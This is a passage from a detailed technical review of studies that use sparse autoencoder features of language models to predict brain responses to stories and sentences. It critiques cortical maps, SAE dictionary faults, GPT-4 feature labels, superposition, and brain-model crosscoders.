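If the meta-analysis counts as a source only where it has a relevant map, five predictions still have two sources: concrete things in posterior temporal cortex and the angular gyrus, events in posterior temporal cortex, emotions in anterior temporal cortex, and places in the angular gyrus. The predictions for emotions and places then depend entirely on Guo, Wu and Yiu's reading of two overlapping studies. Four of the five predictions have a reported score, and those scores are the four highest in the table. If all four were among the seven significant combinations, the probability of so many successes by chance would be 0.012. The stricter count weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. It leaves little support for the claims about social features, because neither of the two predictions about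 them is among the five.

### Which regions belong to the language network

The choice of regions also needs care. Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute their regions to a 2024 review of the language network by Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev. Lepori and colleagues cite the same review for five different areas, three frontal and two temporal, which include neither the angular gyrus nor dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* describes a proposed "core language network" that lies between the sensory regions and widely spread association regions that encode word meanings. The angular gyrus and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex fit better with those association regions, since both were among the seven regions in the meta-analysis.

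Other researchers define the language network differently. *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke* includes the angular gyrus because most language tasks activate it. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* identified the network by grouping areas whose activity rises and falls together, and found that it includes part of the upper frontal lobe. Guo, Wu and Yiu's choice is therefore defensible under some definitions, but it mixes areas that nearly everyone assigns to the language network with areas that many assign to a wider system that processes meaning.

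Without the two disputed regions, 15 combinations remain. Guo, Wu and Yiu predicted seven of these and list five as matches. That would still be a good result if all five were significant, but it depends more heavily on the poorly supported predictions, because the five include both predictions for social features and the one for places in posterior temporal cortex.

### Maps from simpler predictors

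Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that SAE features produce a better map than simpler descriptions of the text:

| Predictors | Overall brain score | Significant combinations | Rank correlation with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic SAE features | 0.285 | 7 of 25 | 0.72 |
| Main directions of variance (PCA) | 0.251 | 3 of 25 | 0.38 |
| Ratings of single words | 0.194 | 2 of 25 | 0.31 (not significant) |
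| Random features | 0.198 | 0 of 25 | 0.04 |

The random features are a useful control because they predicted brain responses slightly better overall than the word ratings did, but produced no map across cortical regions. High brain scores alone therefore do not produce such a map.

The comparison with word ratings is less fair because none of the ratings describes places or events, which account for four of the ten predictions. The main directions of variance have a similar disadvantage, because each direction need not correspond to one kind of meaning.

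Researchers can make such maps without SAEs. Huth and colleagues and Zeng and Gallant made theirs from word vectors that ignore context. A fairer test would sort the words of each story into the same five kinds of meaning, represent them with static embeddings, and compare the resulting map with the SAE map. If the SAE map matched the predictions more closely, context would be a likely reason.

### Features shared across language areas

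Lepori and colleagues chose the features that best predicted one voxel and tested whether these also predicted other voxels, rather than sorting features by meaning and testing each group. They used their main sentence recordings and the Matryoshka features.

For each source voxel, they selected a small set of features and recorded whether each one raised or lowered the predicted response. They then fitted a new regression to each target voxel, using only those features and surprisal. The regression could change the size of each weight but not its sign. For example, if a scenery feature lowered the predicted response of the source voxel, it could not raise the predicted response of the target voxel.

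The average score was 0.51 when both voxels were in the same language area and 0.50 when they were in different ones, so features chosen for a frontal voxel seem to work about as well in the temporal lobe as in the frontal lobe. The difference between people was larger, with an average of 0.61 when both voxels came from the same person and 0.49 when they came from different people. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the whole language network draws on a common set of features, although some features are useful in only some voxels or people.

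These scores probably overestimate performance on new sentences. Lepori and colleagues held out sentences when they fitted the weights for a target voxel, but they had chosen the features using the source voxel's responses to all 200 sentences. If three sentences happened to be especially engaging and an irrelevant feature was active on all three, the source voxel's responses could lead the regression to select that feature. The feature would then help predict the target voxel's responses to the same three sentences. Two voxels in one brain can also share noise, such as the effect of a moment of inattention, which may explain part of the higher score within a person.

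This flaw is unlikely to have hidden a difference between language areas. Neighbouring voxels tend to share more noise than distant ones, so the flaw should have raised scores within an area more than scores across areas. Choosing the features on half of the sentences and testing them on the other half would show whether the flaw hid a difference.

The averages could also hide a difference because the areas contribute unequal numbers of voxels. Because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of voxels, Lepori and colleagues analysed 2,296 of the 5,021 voxels, mostly the better-predicted half in each area. Of these, 1,243 were in the posterior temporal area and 191 in the smallest frontal area. If every pair of voxels counts equally, about 84% of the pairs within an area are posterior temporal pairs. The score of 0.51 is therefore weak evidence about whether frontal voxels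 resemble one another more than they resemble temporal voxels. Separate averages for each pair of areas would be more informative.

### Content about people

Lepori and colleagues found a clear link between features and location, but mostly outside the language areas. For most of the 160 reliable voxels whose responses followed neither difficulty nor abstractness, features chosen for one voxel did not predict the others. But a group of 32 shared ten features, including ones for emotions, people's actions and possessive pronouns.

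They then tested these ten features on 1,490 similar voxels across the left hemisphere. The features predicted responses well in 275 of these voxels, and the researchers checked whether each feature affected the response in the same direction as in the original group. Voxels that matched on at least seven of the ten features were concentrated around the left temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. This region is active when people reason about what others think, an ability called theory of mind.

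In the five people with more than three matching voxels, 143 of the 178 (80.3%) were inside a standard outline of the theory-of-mind region. Among voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different directions, only 20 of 86 (23.3%) were inside it. Lepori and colleagues did not use location to select any of these voxels, so the clustering is good evidence that the features identify a real group. However, neighbouring voxels are not independent, so this is evidence of a pattern in five people rather than 178 separate observations.

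The other three people may lack the pattern, or the recordings may have been too noisy to show it. The outline also came from other people's brains, and nobody tested which areas theory-of-mind reasoning activates in these eight people, so Lepori and colleagues do not claim that the voxels belong to each person's own theory-of-mind region.

Most of the matching voxels were next to the posterior temporal language area, and fewer were inside the two temporal language areas. Guo, Wu and Yiu instead list social features as matching their predictions in inferior frontal and anterior temporal cortex. They had no separate region for the temporoparietal junction, so some of it could have fallen within their angular gyrus or posterior temporal region, depending on where they drew the boundaries. They did not predict that social features would do well in either region.

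### Whether the two results conflict

The two groups' results can both be correct because their measures differ. In a made-up example, two regions respond to the same two features, which are uncorrelated and vary equally:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 3 × emotion + 1 × place | 1 × emotion + 3 × place |
| Variance explained by emotion alone | 90% | 10% |
| Variance explained by place alone | 10% | 90% |
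| Variance explained by both | 100% | 100% |

Suppose emotion and place features both help predict two brain regions, but emotion features predict region 1 best and place features predict region 2 best. Guo, Wu and Yiu's method would show a strong map between features and regions. Lepori and colleagues' method would show the two regions sharing both kinds of feature, because it would select both for each region and then adjust their weights. The finding that language areas share features therefore doesn't show that they respond equally strongly to each feature. Lepori and colleagues found that content features improved on surprisal more in temporal than in frontal areas.

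The results also differ partly because the studies examined different regions. Lepori and colleagues found similar features throughout the core language network and a distinct group of voxels mostly outside it. Guo, Wu and Yiu compared language areas with the angular gyrus and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which may have different functions from the language areas. Their map might therefore mainly reflect differences between the language network and its surroundings. But one of their better-supported results is that posterior temporal cortex is associated with concrete things and anterior temporal cortex with emotions, and both areas are within the language network on almost any definition.

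Even this contrast could partly come from neighbouring networks. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* found that the language network lies beside networks linked to theory of mind and memory in several parts of the cortex. A standard outline of anterior temporal cortex, like the one Guo, Wu and Yiu used, could include language voxels in one person and theory-of-mind voxels in another. Features for emotions or social life might then predict the region well because of the theory-of-mind voxels.

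What people heard also matters. Guo, Wu and Yiu's stories can develop a character's intentions or the layout of a house, while Lepori and colleagues' six-word sentences can only mention an emotion or a place. Regional differences might appear only when meaning builds up over several sentences. But stories also introduce correlations between kinds of meaning. If a storyteller mostly describes emotions in scenes with other people, features for emotions and social life will tend to predict the same voxels.

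Language areas could share similar features and still be organised internally. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* recorded individual neurons in the left prefrontal cortex and found that they responded selectively to particular word meanings, depending on the sentence. Neurons for different meanings could be mixed together in every language area, in which case each area would draw on many of the same features even though its neurons were highly selective.

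In a decisive experiment, researchers would locate both the language network and the theory-of-mind network in each participant, then record brain responses to many hours of stories that vary the five kinds of meaning as independently as possible. They would choose features on some stories and test them on others, use equal numbers of features for each kind of meaning, and include surprisal and word rate in every encoding model. If the map came from neighbouring networks, the differences between language areas should disappear, while those between the language network and its surroundings should remain. If the language areas themselves specialise, emotion features should still have a relative advantage in anterior temporal cortex, and features for concrete things in posterior temporal cortex.

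Repeating that analysis at early and late layers would test whether the map helps explain why the middle layers predict brain responses best. Guo, Wu and Yiu present the map and the middle-layer peak as parts of a single explanation, but they mapped only layer 24. Yang, He and colleagues found much the same map at every layer of a multilingual model, although they did not separate kinds of meaning. If the five kinds had the same preferred regions at layers 4 and 44, only with lower scores, the map would be a general property of the model's semantic features and would not explain the middle-layer peak. If the regional preferences were much weaker at those layers, even with equal numbers of features, the distinctions of meaning that the middle layers represent would give them an advantage.

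## Whether SAE features are the right units of comparison

The semantic scores, the preference for general features and the map of the cortex all describe a layer through the features of one SAE. A second SAE trained on the same layer might divide that layer's content differently. Researchers who study language models without brain data have documented several faults in SAE dictionaries. Some of these faults seriously weaken claims about individual features but hardly affect the score of a large group of features.

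### Faults in the dictionary

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have one feature for animals, while a larger one might have separate features for dogs, cats and horses. A still larger one might have a feature for each breed. All three dictionaries could reconstruct the layer well, so the number of animal features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

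Absorption, the fault that Matryoshka SAEs reduce, makes a feature that looks general fail to activate in some cases it should cover. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it with spelling, where the correct answer is always clear. In Gemma-2-2b they found a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with "s" but was inactive on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and it represented the first letter along with the rest of the word. Someone who read only the passages that most activated the first feature would give it a sensible label and miss the exception.

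An SAE starts training from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only these numbers between runs. Their dictionaries for one part of Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 features each, but only 30% of the features were shared across runs. For example, one run might produce a feature for funerals, while another produces separate features for churches and grief. SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind that Guo, Wu and Yiu trained, were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs.

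SAE features are not always the smallest meaningful parts of a layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and a feature for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. Larger dictionaries contained information that smaller ones missed, but they also contained features that were combinations of others, so no dictionary size gives the correct list of features.

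An accurate label for an SAE feature doesn't show that the network has learned about what the label describes. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar automated interpretability scores for SAEs trained on transformers with random weights and SAEs trained on trained transformers. These scores measure how well a language model can tell from a feature's written description where the feature is active. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a feature can respond to "dog" wherever it occurs, and the label "dogs" will fit, even though the network contains no knowledge about dogs.

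### What the faults do to a brain comparison

Splitting should do little harm to the score of a whole category. If features for dogs, cats and horses replace a feature for animals, a regression can add the three together and recover roughly the original. Guo, Wu and Yiu checked this at layer 24 of GPT-2 XL by varying the SAE:

| Features in the dictionary | Active features per token | All features | Semantic features | Semantic share of full r |
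|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 50 | 0.298 | 0.268 | 90% |
| About 16,000 (main analysis) | 50 | 0.304 | 0.285 | 94% |
| About 32,000 | 50 | 0.305 | 0.287 | 94% |
| About 16,000 | 30 | 0.296 | 0.262 | 89% |
| About 16,000 | 80 | 0.303 | 0.282 | 93% |

They also trained each SAE from three random starting points, and the results had a standard deviation below 0.003. This is good evidence that the 94% doesn't depend on a lucky starting point, but it doesn't show that the three dictionaries contained the same features. Features for churches and grief might together predict a voxel's responses as well as a feature for funerals does, so two dictionaries with little in common could have almost identical scores.

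The layer curve is more likely to be distorted, because each layer has its own SAE, which may split concepts more or less finely than the SAEs at other layers. Varying the dictionary only at layer 24 cannot detect such differences.

Absorption can also move information between categories. In the spelling example, some of the information about first letters went into a feature for the word "short", which a labeller could reasonably call semantic. Anything that word form contributed to an encoding model's predictions would then be counted as a contribution of meaning. It is unknown how often this happens in the SAEs for GPT-2 XL. The lexical features at layer 24 predict almost nothing, which could mean that word form matters little to the brain areas tested, or that features for particular words have absorbed the information about word form.

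All of these faults matter for claims about individual features. The claim that a voxel responds to emotions but not to scenery depends on a dictionary that has one feature for each, without large gaps. Lepori and colleagues reduced the risk of gaps by using a Matryoshka SAE, but they tested only one training run. They acknowledge that the SAE's features limit which interpretations are possible, and that some features remain opaque.

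Neither group reports results for an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the same model, a control that is needed given the results from random networks. GPT-4 would probably give many of this SAE's features semantic labels, because they would respond to particular words. The brain score of those features would show how well a "semantic" category can predict brain responses from word identity alone. The difference between that score and the trained model's 0.285 would show how much learning added.

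SAE features' weak causal control over model output is the least important criticism here. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines steer a language model's output better than SAE features do, which raises doubts about whether the model computes with those features. Lepori and colleagues reply that this does not affect their method, which needs only an interpretable set of predictors learned without labels.

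The reply is convincing for claims about voxels. If a feature is active on sentences about emotions and a voxel responds to the same sentences, the description of the voxel holds whether or not Gemma uses that feature to choose its next word. The reply is also convincing for the claim that information about meaning is most accessible in the middle layers. It is not convincing for the claim that the later layers drop semantic content because the model no longer needs it, since that claim is about what the model does with its features. It also would not support a claim that brains and language models process sentences through the same steps.

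### How far to trust the labels

The semantic explanation also depends on how GPT-4 sorted the features. For each feature, Guo, Wu and Yiu gave GPT-4 the 20 tokens that activated the feature most strongly, each with five tokens of context, and asked for a short description and exactly one category. That is enough context to recognise a feature for furniture or relative pronouns, but too little to recognise one that follows the topic of a paragraph or the tone of a story. GPT-4 may have put such features in the "other" category or labelled them by a coincidental pattern in the nearby tokens.

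Giving each feature only one label is a poor fit for these categories because they can overlap. The semantic, syntactic and lexical labels describe what a feature responds to, while the prediction label describes how its activity correlates with the model's uncertainty about the next token. A feature with a clear meaning can easily have such a correlation. When the researchers raised the required correlation from 0.3 to 0.7, prediction features fell from 24% of the dictionary to 11%, while semantic features rose from 37% to 44%. About half of the features that left the prediction category must have become semantic. The score for semantic features rose only from 0.278 to 0.291, so the threshold affects the counts more than the score.

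One feature that the researchers list as borderline responded to "it suddenly became clear", "surprisingly, the door" and "unexpectedly found". These phrases are all about surprise, but they may also come at points where the next word is hard to guess. If this feature helps predict a voxel's response, the voxel could be responding to the idea of surprise or to that difficulty. Labeling the feature as only about meaning or only about difficulty would leave out the other possibility.

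At layer 24, the human checks of GPT-4's labels gave these results:

| GPT-4's label | Students agreed | Most common correction |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 82% | Other (9%) |
| Syntactic | 86% | Other (8%) |
| Lexical | 84% | Other (7%) |
| Prediction | 79% | Other (14%) |
| Other | 62% | Prediction (17%) |

The category "other" is for features with no consistent pattern, so GPT-4's typical mistake was to find a pattern where people saw none. Average agreement was 78.6%. The scale on which Guo, Wu and Yiu report 0.81, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance, which is 20% for five equally large groups:

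$$\kappa = \frac{0.786 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2} \approx 0.73$$

The kappa of 0.73 is respectable for a task like this but lower than the reported 0.81, which may instead be the agreement between the two students. Applying the students' corrections to the whole dictionary would reduce the semantic category from 41% of the features to about 36%.

The researchers tried to reduce the effect of the forced choice in two ways. When GPT-4 gave each feature a confidence for every category, the variance that only semantic features explain was 0.045 instead of 0.048. When they kept only features with a confidence above 0.8 for some category, which left 78% of the dictionary, the semantic score was 0.288. Both checks address cases where GPT-4 was unsure, but not its confident mistakes, including any that come from a blind spot it shares with the models whose features it labels.

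The labels are therefore reliable enough to support the broad claim that semantic features predict brain responses better than the other categories do, but not claims about exact shares of variance or small differences between layers.

### Other interpretable predictors

If SAE features are the right units, they should have some advantage over simpler descriptions of the same text. The obvious alternative is the layer's main directions of variance (PCA), which, unlike SAE features, are the same every time they are computed. At layer 24, the PCA directions scored 0.251 and semantic SAE features scored 0.285.

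This difference says little about which axes are better. Suppose a researcher keeps every PCA direction and does not rescale them. If $X$ contains the layer's original coordinates, the new ones are $XQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation. Any weights $\beta$ on the old coordinates have a counterpart $\gamma = Q^\top\beta$ on the new ones, with

$$XQ\gamma = X\beta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\gamma\rVert = \lVert\beta\rVert .$$

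The predictions and the ridge penalty are the same, so the brain score must be too. PCA therefore scored below the full layer's 0.310 because the researchers kept only the leading directions (or rescaled them), not because its axes mix meanings. More generally, ridge regression gives the same score for a layer's natural axes as for any rotation of them. Lasso can give different scores, because the number of non-zero weights that a good prediction needs depends on the axes.

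*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more serious alternative to SAE features. Each predictor is a language model's answer to a yes/no question about the text, so the researcher knows what it means before fitting anything and doesn't have to label features afterwards. However, the answers may be wrong, and the method can only find content that someone thought to ask about.

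The two SAE studies reached different results on how well questions predict brain responses. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's stories, questions did almost as well as semantic features (0.278 against 0.285). The difference was not significant, and although eight listeners are too few to establish that the two are equal, any difference is probably small. Lepori and colleagues found that Matryoshka features combined with surprisal predicted responses in the language network better than either questions or the 985-dimensional word vectors of Huth and colleagues.

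Several differences could explain this. Lepori and colleagues used the 29 questions that Benara and colleagues had selected, from a pool of 674, for their final fMRI model. For each sentence, they averaged the answers from three set-ups of two language models. Most of those answers would probably be "no" for a six-word sentence about chicken dumplings, which leaves little variation to use for prediction. A longer list, with questions suited to isolated sentences, might close the gap. The regression also had thousands of SAE features available, compared with 29 questions.

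Like surprisal, the answers to the questions do not come from any particular layer, so they cannot produce a layer curve. This limitation matters more for the middle-layer peak than their score does. Researchers could still use the answers as a fixed measure of content by testing how accurately a weighted sum of each layer's activity recovers each one. If the answers that best predict brain responses were also recovered most accurately from the middle layers, that would support the semantic explanation without any SAE, and the list of questions would be the same size for every layer.

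### When superposition hides a match

Despite their faults, SAE features could reveal a similarity that a layer's raw coordinates conceal. Suppose two systems represent the same three features, which vary independently and equally, but each has only two units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | time + place | emotion |
| System 2 | time | place + emotion |

A regression from system 2 to system 1 can predict time exactly, but it recovers only half the variance of place and half that of emotion, because system 2 adds the two together. It therefore explains 75% of the variance in system 1's first unit, 50% in its second and two-thirds overall, even though both systems represent the same things.

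*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas for this effect in linear regression and in two measures that compare patterns of similarity. All three results depend on how the features' directions overlap within each system, as well as on which features the systems share. For random directions and equally variable features, the average share a regression can explain is the number of units divided by the number of features. With 1,600 units and 16,000 features, that share would be 10%.

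Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) studied the problem in vision in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. According to Lepori and colleagues' summary, when superposition obscures what a model and the brain share, separating the features with SAEs can raise their measured similarity.

Individual SAE features also seem to match voxels fairly well in vision. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, paired each voxel in the visual cortex with the most similar SAE feature from any layer of six vision models. The similarity, equivalent here to a correlation, averaged 0.24, compared with 0.34 for the predictions of full encoding models. They chose each feature and measured its similarity on the same images, but with thousands of images per person, this should inflate the average only slightly.

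SAE features have not shown the same benefit for language, where they predict brain responses no better than the dense layer does. If superposition had hidden 90% of a match, they should have predicted those responses far better. However, the 10% figure assumes that all features vary equally, which real features do not. A few broad features probably account for much of the variation in both the layer and the voxels, and a regression on the dense vectors can already find them. This would fit the strong results for the 128 most general features. An SAE that recovered the true features only roughly would also improve prediction by less than the theoretical maximum.

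The choice of units can change a study's conclusion even when the score stays the same. *Back to the Feature* analyzed ECoG recordings and found that a language model's raw coordinates made different cortical regions and moments look much alike. With lasso regression on SAE features, different sets of features distinguished the regions. The researchers attribute the earlier similarity to raw coordinates that each mix several meanings. This seems to contradict Lepori and colleagues, who also used lasso on SAE features but found that language areas share the same features. Electrodes record much faster signals than fMRI, so they could detect differences in when regions use a feature, which averaging over a whole sentence would hide.

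### Features learned from the brain and the model together

All these methods start from the language model, so they can miss anything the brain represents and the model does not. A crosscoder treats the model and the brain equally. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a kind of SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers or several models. The Japanese paper *クロスコーダーを用いた脳と言語モデルにおける内部表現の特徴量比較* (Aoki, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) replaced one of the models with brain data.

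Their Brain-LM crosscoder receives a scan, $x_b$, and the language model's vector for the same moment, $x_m$, averaged over the preceding 2 to 8 seconds to allow for the slow blood response. It turns both into one list of feature activations, $z$, and reconstructs both from it:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_b^\top x_b + W_m^\top x_m + c\big), \qquad \hat{x}_b = W_b z, \qquad \hat{x}_m = W_m z$$

Each feature $i$ therefore has two directions, $d_i^b$ among the voxels and $d_i^m$ in the language model's layer. The researchers scaled both inputs to the same average length, then compared the lengths of the two directions:

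$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^b \rVert - \lVert d_i^m \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_i^b \rVert, \lVert d_i^m \rVert\big)}$$

If the brain direction is five times as long as the model direction, $r_i$ is 0.8. Aoki and colleagues called a feature brain-dominant if $r_i$ was above 0.5, model-dominant if it was below −0.5, and shared if it was between −0.2 and 0.2, which leaves some features unclassified. They used recordings of one person listening to 83 stories. This person's recordings were the most reliable in the collection, which Guo, Wu and Yiu also used. For the language model, they used layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The dictionary had 1,024 features, with 64 active for each scan.

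About 24% of the features were shared between the brain and the model. When the researchers trained a crosscoder on scans in shuffled order, so that each scan was paired with the wrong text, the share fell to 4%. One shared feature responded to descriptions of places and had large weights in two brain areas known to process scenes. A brain-dominant feature responded to conflict, depression and revenge, and a model-dominant one to colloquial speech full of hesitations. Aoki and colleagues suggest that colloquial speech is unusual for the language model because most of its training text was written.

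The shuffled control shows that shared features depend on timing, but not that they represent language. Word rate and position in a story also affect both the scan and the model's vector at each moment, and shuffling removes that link too. Pairing each scan with text from the same point in a different story would preserve the effect of position while removing the shared content.

Brain-dominant features are harder to trust. The crosscoder reconstructed the scans with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with roughly 0.1 for encoding models on the same kind of data. Aoki and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain responses contain features the language model cannot explain. But part of the difference must be noise, because the crosscoder receives the scan it reconstructs, noise included, whereas an encoding model predicts the scan from the text. Many brain-dominant features also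 had no clear meaning, and the weights of one formed stripes across the cortex, which the researchers attribute to a scanning artifact.

The crosscoder also captures much less of the language model than an ordinary SAE does. Its average correlation with the model's vectors was 0.52, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variance, while the SAEs of Guo, Wu and Yiu captured at least 94%. A feature could be missing from the shared group only because the crosscoder's dictionary was too small to include it.

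Work on pairs of language models suggests further caution about features that seem to belong to only one side. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that an L1 penalty can make a crosscoder assign a concept to one model when both have it. The penalty grows with the length of each direction, so training can shrink a short one to zero. Aoki and colleagues used TopK, which has no such penalty. Anthropic researchers also report, in a 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, that features exclusive to one model tend to combine several meanings, because each must carry more information to be worth including in the dictionary. They made such features easier to interpret by reserving a few other features for shared content and giving those a lower sparsity penalty. The same measure might help with the brain-dominant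 features that nobody could label.

*Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* (ICML 2026) also uses Brain-LM crosscoders but classifies features by how much each one contributes to predicting the brain and the model. In its results, language about the body, family and actions tends to be brain-specific, and colloquial expressions again tend to be model-specific. The agreement on colloquial expressions is encouraging because the two studies classify features by different rules. The brain-specific topics also fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that language models capture social, emotional and physical knowledge relatively poorly.

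A feature called "specific" to one side can still be present in the other, at least under the first rule. The feature for negative emotions had an $r_i$ of 0.80, so its direction in the language model was a fifth as long as its direction in the brain. Gemma also has an emotion feature, which was one of the best predictors of voxels tuned to abstract sentences.

Crosscoders have the usual faults of SAEs, including dependence on the training run, and a crosscoder trained on only one layer cannot explain why middle layers predict brain responses best. A crosscoder trained on brain responses and several layers at once would be more useful for that. Every layer would share one dictionary, so researchers could follow a brain-related feature through the model and see in which layer its decoder vector is longest. Sharing a dictionary would also avoid the changing feature counts that complicate comparing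 separately trained SAEs.

### Whether different models share brain-related features

If brain-related features were accidents of one model or one SAE, other models should not have them. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, tested this with models that process video, sound and text together. Their tool, Brain-Scope, combines TopK SAEs with a regression that uses the SAE features to predict the fMRI responses of people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They selected features that predict brain responses, matched them between models and correlated their activity over time. The correlation was stronger than after any of about 12,000 shifts of one model's feature activity in time relative to the other's (p = 1/12,045).

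The shifts rule out coincidence, but both models processed the same episodes, so two features that respond whenever someone starts speaking would easily pass the test. The result therefore shows that different models have features that follow the same events and help predict brain responses, but not that these features represent anything as specific as an emotion or a place. It is also only indirect evidence about language, because it comes from audiovisual models and television.

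Zhang and colleagues also set the brain-related features to zero. In all three models they tested, this weakened the prediction of brain responses more than removing other features with similar activity did. Some of that loss is expected, because they had chosen the features for their ability to predict the brain. The effect on Qwen3-Omni's own performance is more informative. Its accuracy on a test of audiovisual understanding fell by 9.6 percentage points, so its performance depends on some of the features that predict the brain. The language studies lack this causal evidence. However, Zhang and colleagues report a loss of accuracy in only one of the three models, so how well a feature predicts the brain is not a reliable guide to its importance for the model.

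## What brain recordings can and cannot distinguish

Even if an SAE recovered a language model's features perfectly, the brain recordings would limit what researchers could learn from those features. Each fMRI voxel combines the activity of many neurons, and the voxels in Guo, Wu and Yiu's story recordings have three times the volume of those in Lepori and colleagues' sentence recordings. If a voxel responds to both food and places, fMRI may not show whether it contains a separate group of neurons for each or neurons that respond to both.

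Voxels with mixed responses seem to be common. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues fitted an encoding model to the answers to each of 606 yes/no questions about the text, then kept the best question for each voxel. On average, the model using that question reached about half the correlation of the full encoding model, which did better in 79% of voxels. Some of those voxels may respond to a single kind of content that none of the questions describes well, but a single label would leave out much of what most voxels respond to.

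### Two features in the same scans

Timing is a more serious problem for stories. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that two-second scans mix the meanings of individual words with the meaning of the phrases they form. As a result, two features can be impossible to tell apart even if they never respond to the same word.

In a made-up example, the word "mother" activates a family feature and "cried" activates an emotion feature. One storyteller always uses the two words together. A voxel responds only to the family feature, by 2 units each time a word activates it.

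| Scan | Family words | Emotion words | Measured response | Prediction with weights of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 (another storyteller) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 (another storyteller) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In scans 1 to 4, any two weights for family and emotion that add up to 2 fit the responses perfectly. Ridge regression would set both weights to 1. These weights are wrong, but they would also perfectly predict responses to a held-out story by the same storyteller. The error appears only in scans 5 and 6, where family and emotion occur separately.

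Real features rarely overlap completely. If two features have a correlation of $\rho$ across scans, least squares estimates each weight with a variance

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as large as it would be for uncorrelated features. For a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 5.3. Six hours of stories would then separate the two features only as well as about 70 minutes of stories in which they varied independently.

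Faster recordings could separate the brain's response to "mother" from its response to "cried", because the words start at different times. They would not help with features that follow the topic of a whole passage. If every passage about a mother is also sad, researchers would need different stories to separate the response to mothers from the response to sadness.

### What eight people and 200 sentences allow

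The two main SAE studies have opposite weaknesses. Lepori and colleagues used unrelated sentences, which break up many of the correlations found in stories, but they used only 200. Even if none of the roughly 11,000 active features were related to a voxel's responses, the best one would typically correlate with the voxel's responses to the training sentences at about 0.3 by chance, assuming the features were independent. Testing on new sentences keeps these chance correlations from raising the brain score, but a researcher reading the list of selected features can still mistake one for a real preference of the voxel.

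The story recordings give the regression far more data. If the scans were independent and every SAE feature were unrelated to a voxel's responses, the highest correlation between any feature and those responses would be only about 0.04. The actual chance level is higher because neighbouring scans resemble each other, but chance correlations are still a smaller problem here than correlations between the features.

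Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that they had enough data for ridge regression because their semantic features overlap so much. This argument is reasonable for the score of the whole category, but not for the weight on any single feature.

Eight participants are enough to show that a pattern exists in particular brains, especially if it appears separately in each person, but they provide weaker evidence of how common the pattern is. Even a pattern found in all eight could be present in only 69% of the population, by the usual 95% standard. Lepori and colleagues found a cluster of voxels tuned to content about people in five of eight participants, which gives a 95% interval for its prevalence of 24% to 91%.

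Guo, Wu and Yiu report that their study had an 81% chance of detecting the differences they found between cortical regions. They calculated this from the effect size in their own data, so the figure adds little to the significance test. A calculation based on an effect size from earlier research would have been more informative.

### Prediction and use

A high brain score shows that the brain response contains information related to the features, but the brain may not use that information to understand language. For example, a voxel might respond to a storyteller's raised voice, and a feature for anger would predict that response because angry passages tend to be louder.

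A low score is also ambiguous, because the features may be unrelated to the response or related to it in a way that a linear model can't capture. Suppose a voxel responds whenever the tone of a sentence clashes with the event it describes, such as when cheerful words describe a disaster or gloomy words describe a success. If tone and event vary independently and each is positive half the time, neither one alone correlates with the response. A linear encoding model using these two features would score zero, even though together they determine the response exactly.

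To find out whether comprehension depends on particular brain activity, researchers need cases where that activity changes. *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that damage to the language network causes language deficits. The network as a whole is therefore necessary for normal language, but a lesion affects far more than the neurons that respond to one feature.

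### The order of layers in faster recordings

Electrodes on the surface of the brain avoid the two-second blur. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) used recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. They reduced each GPT-2 XL layer's vector for each word to 50 numbers. For every electrode and layer, they fitted separate regressions at 161 time lags, from two seconds before to two seconds after each word began. Their main analysis used the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as most likely to come next.

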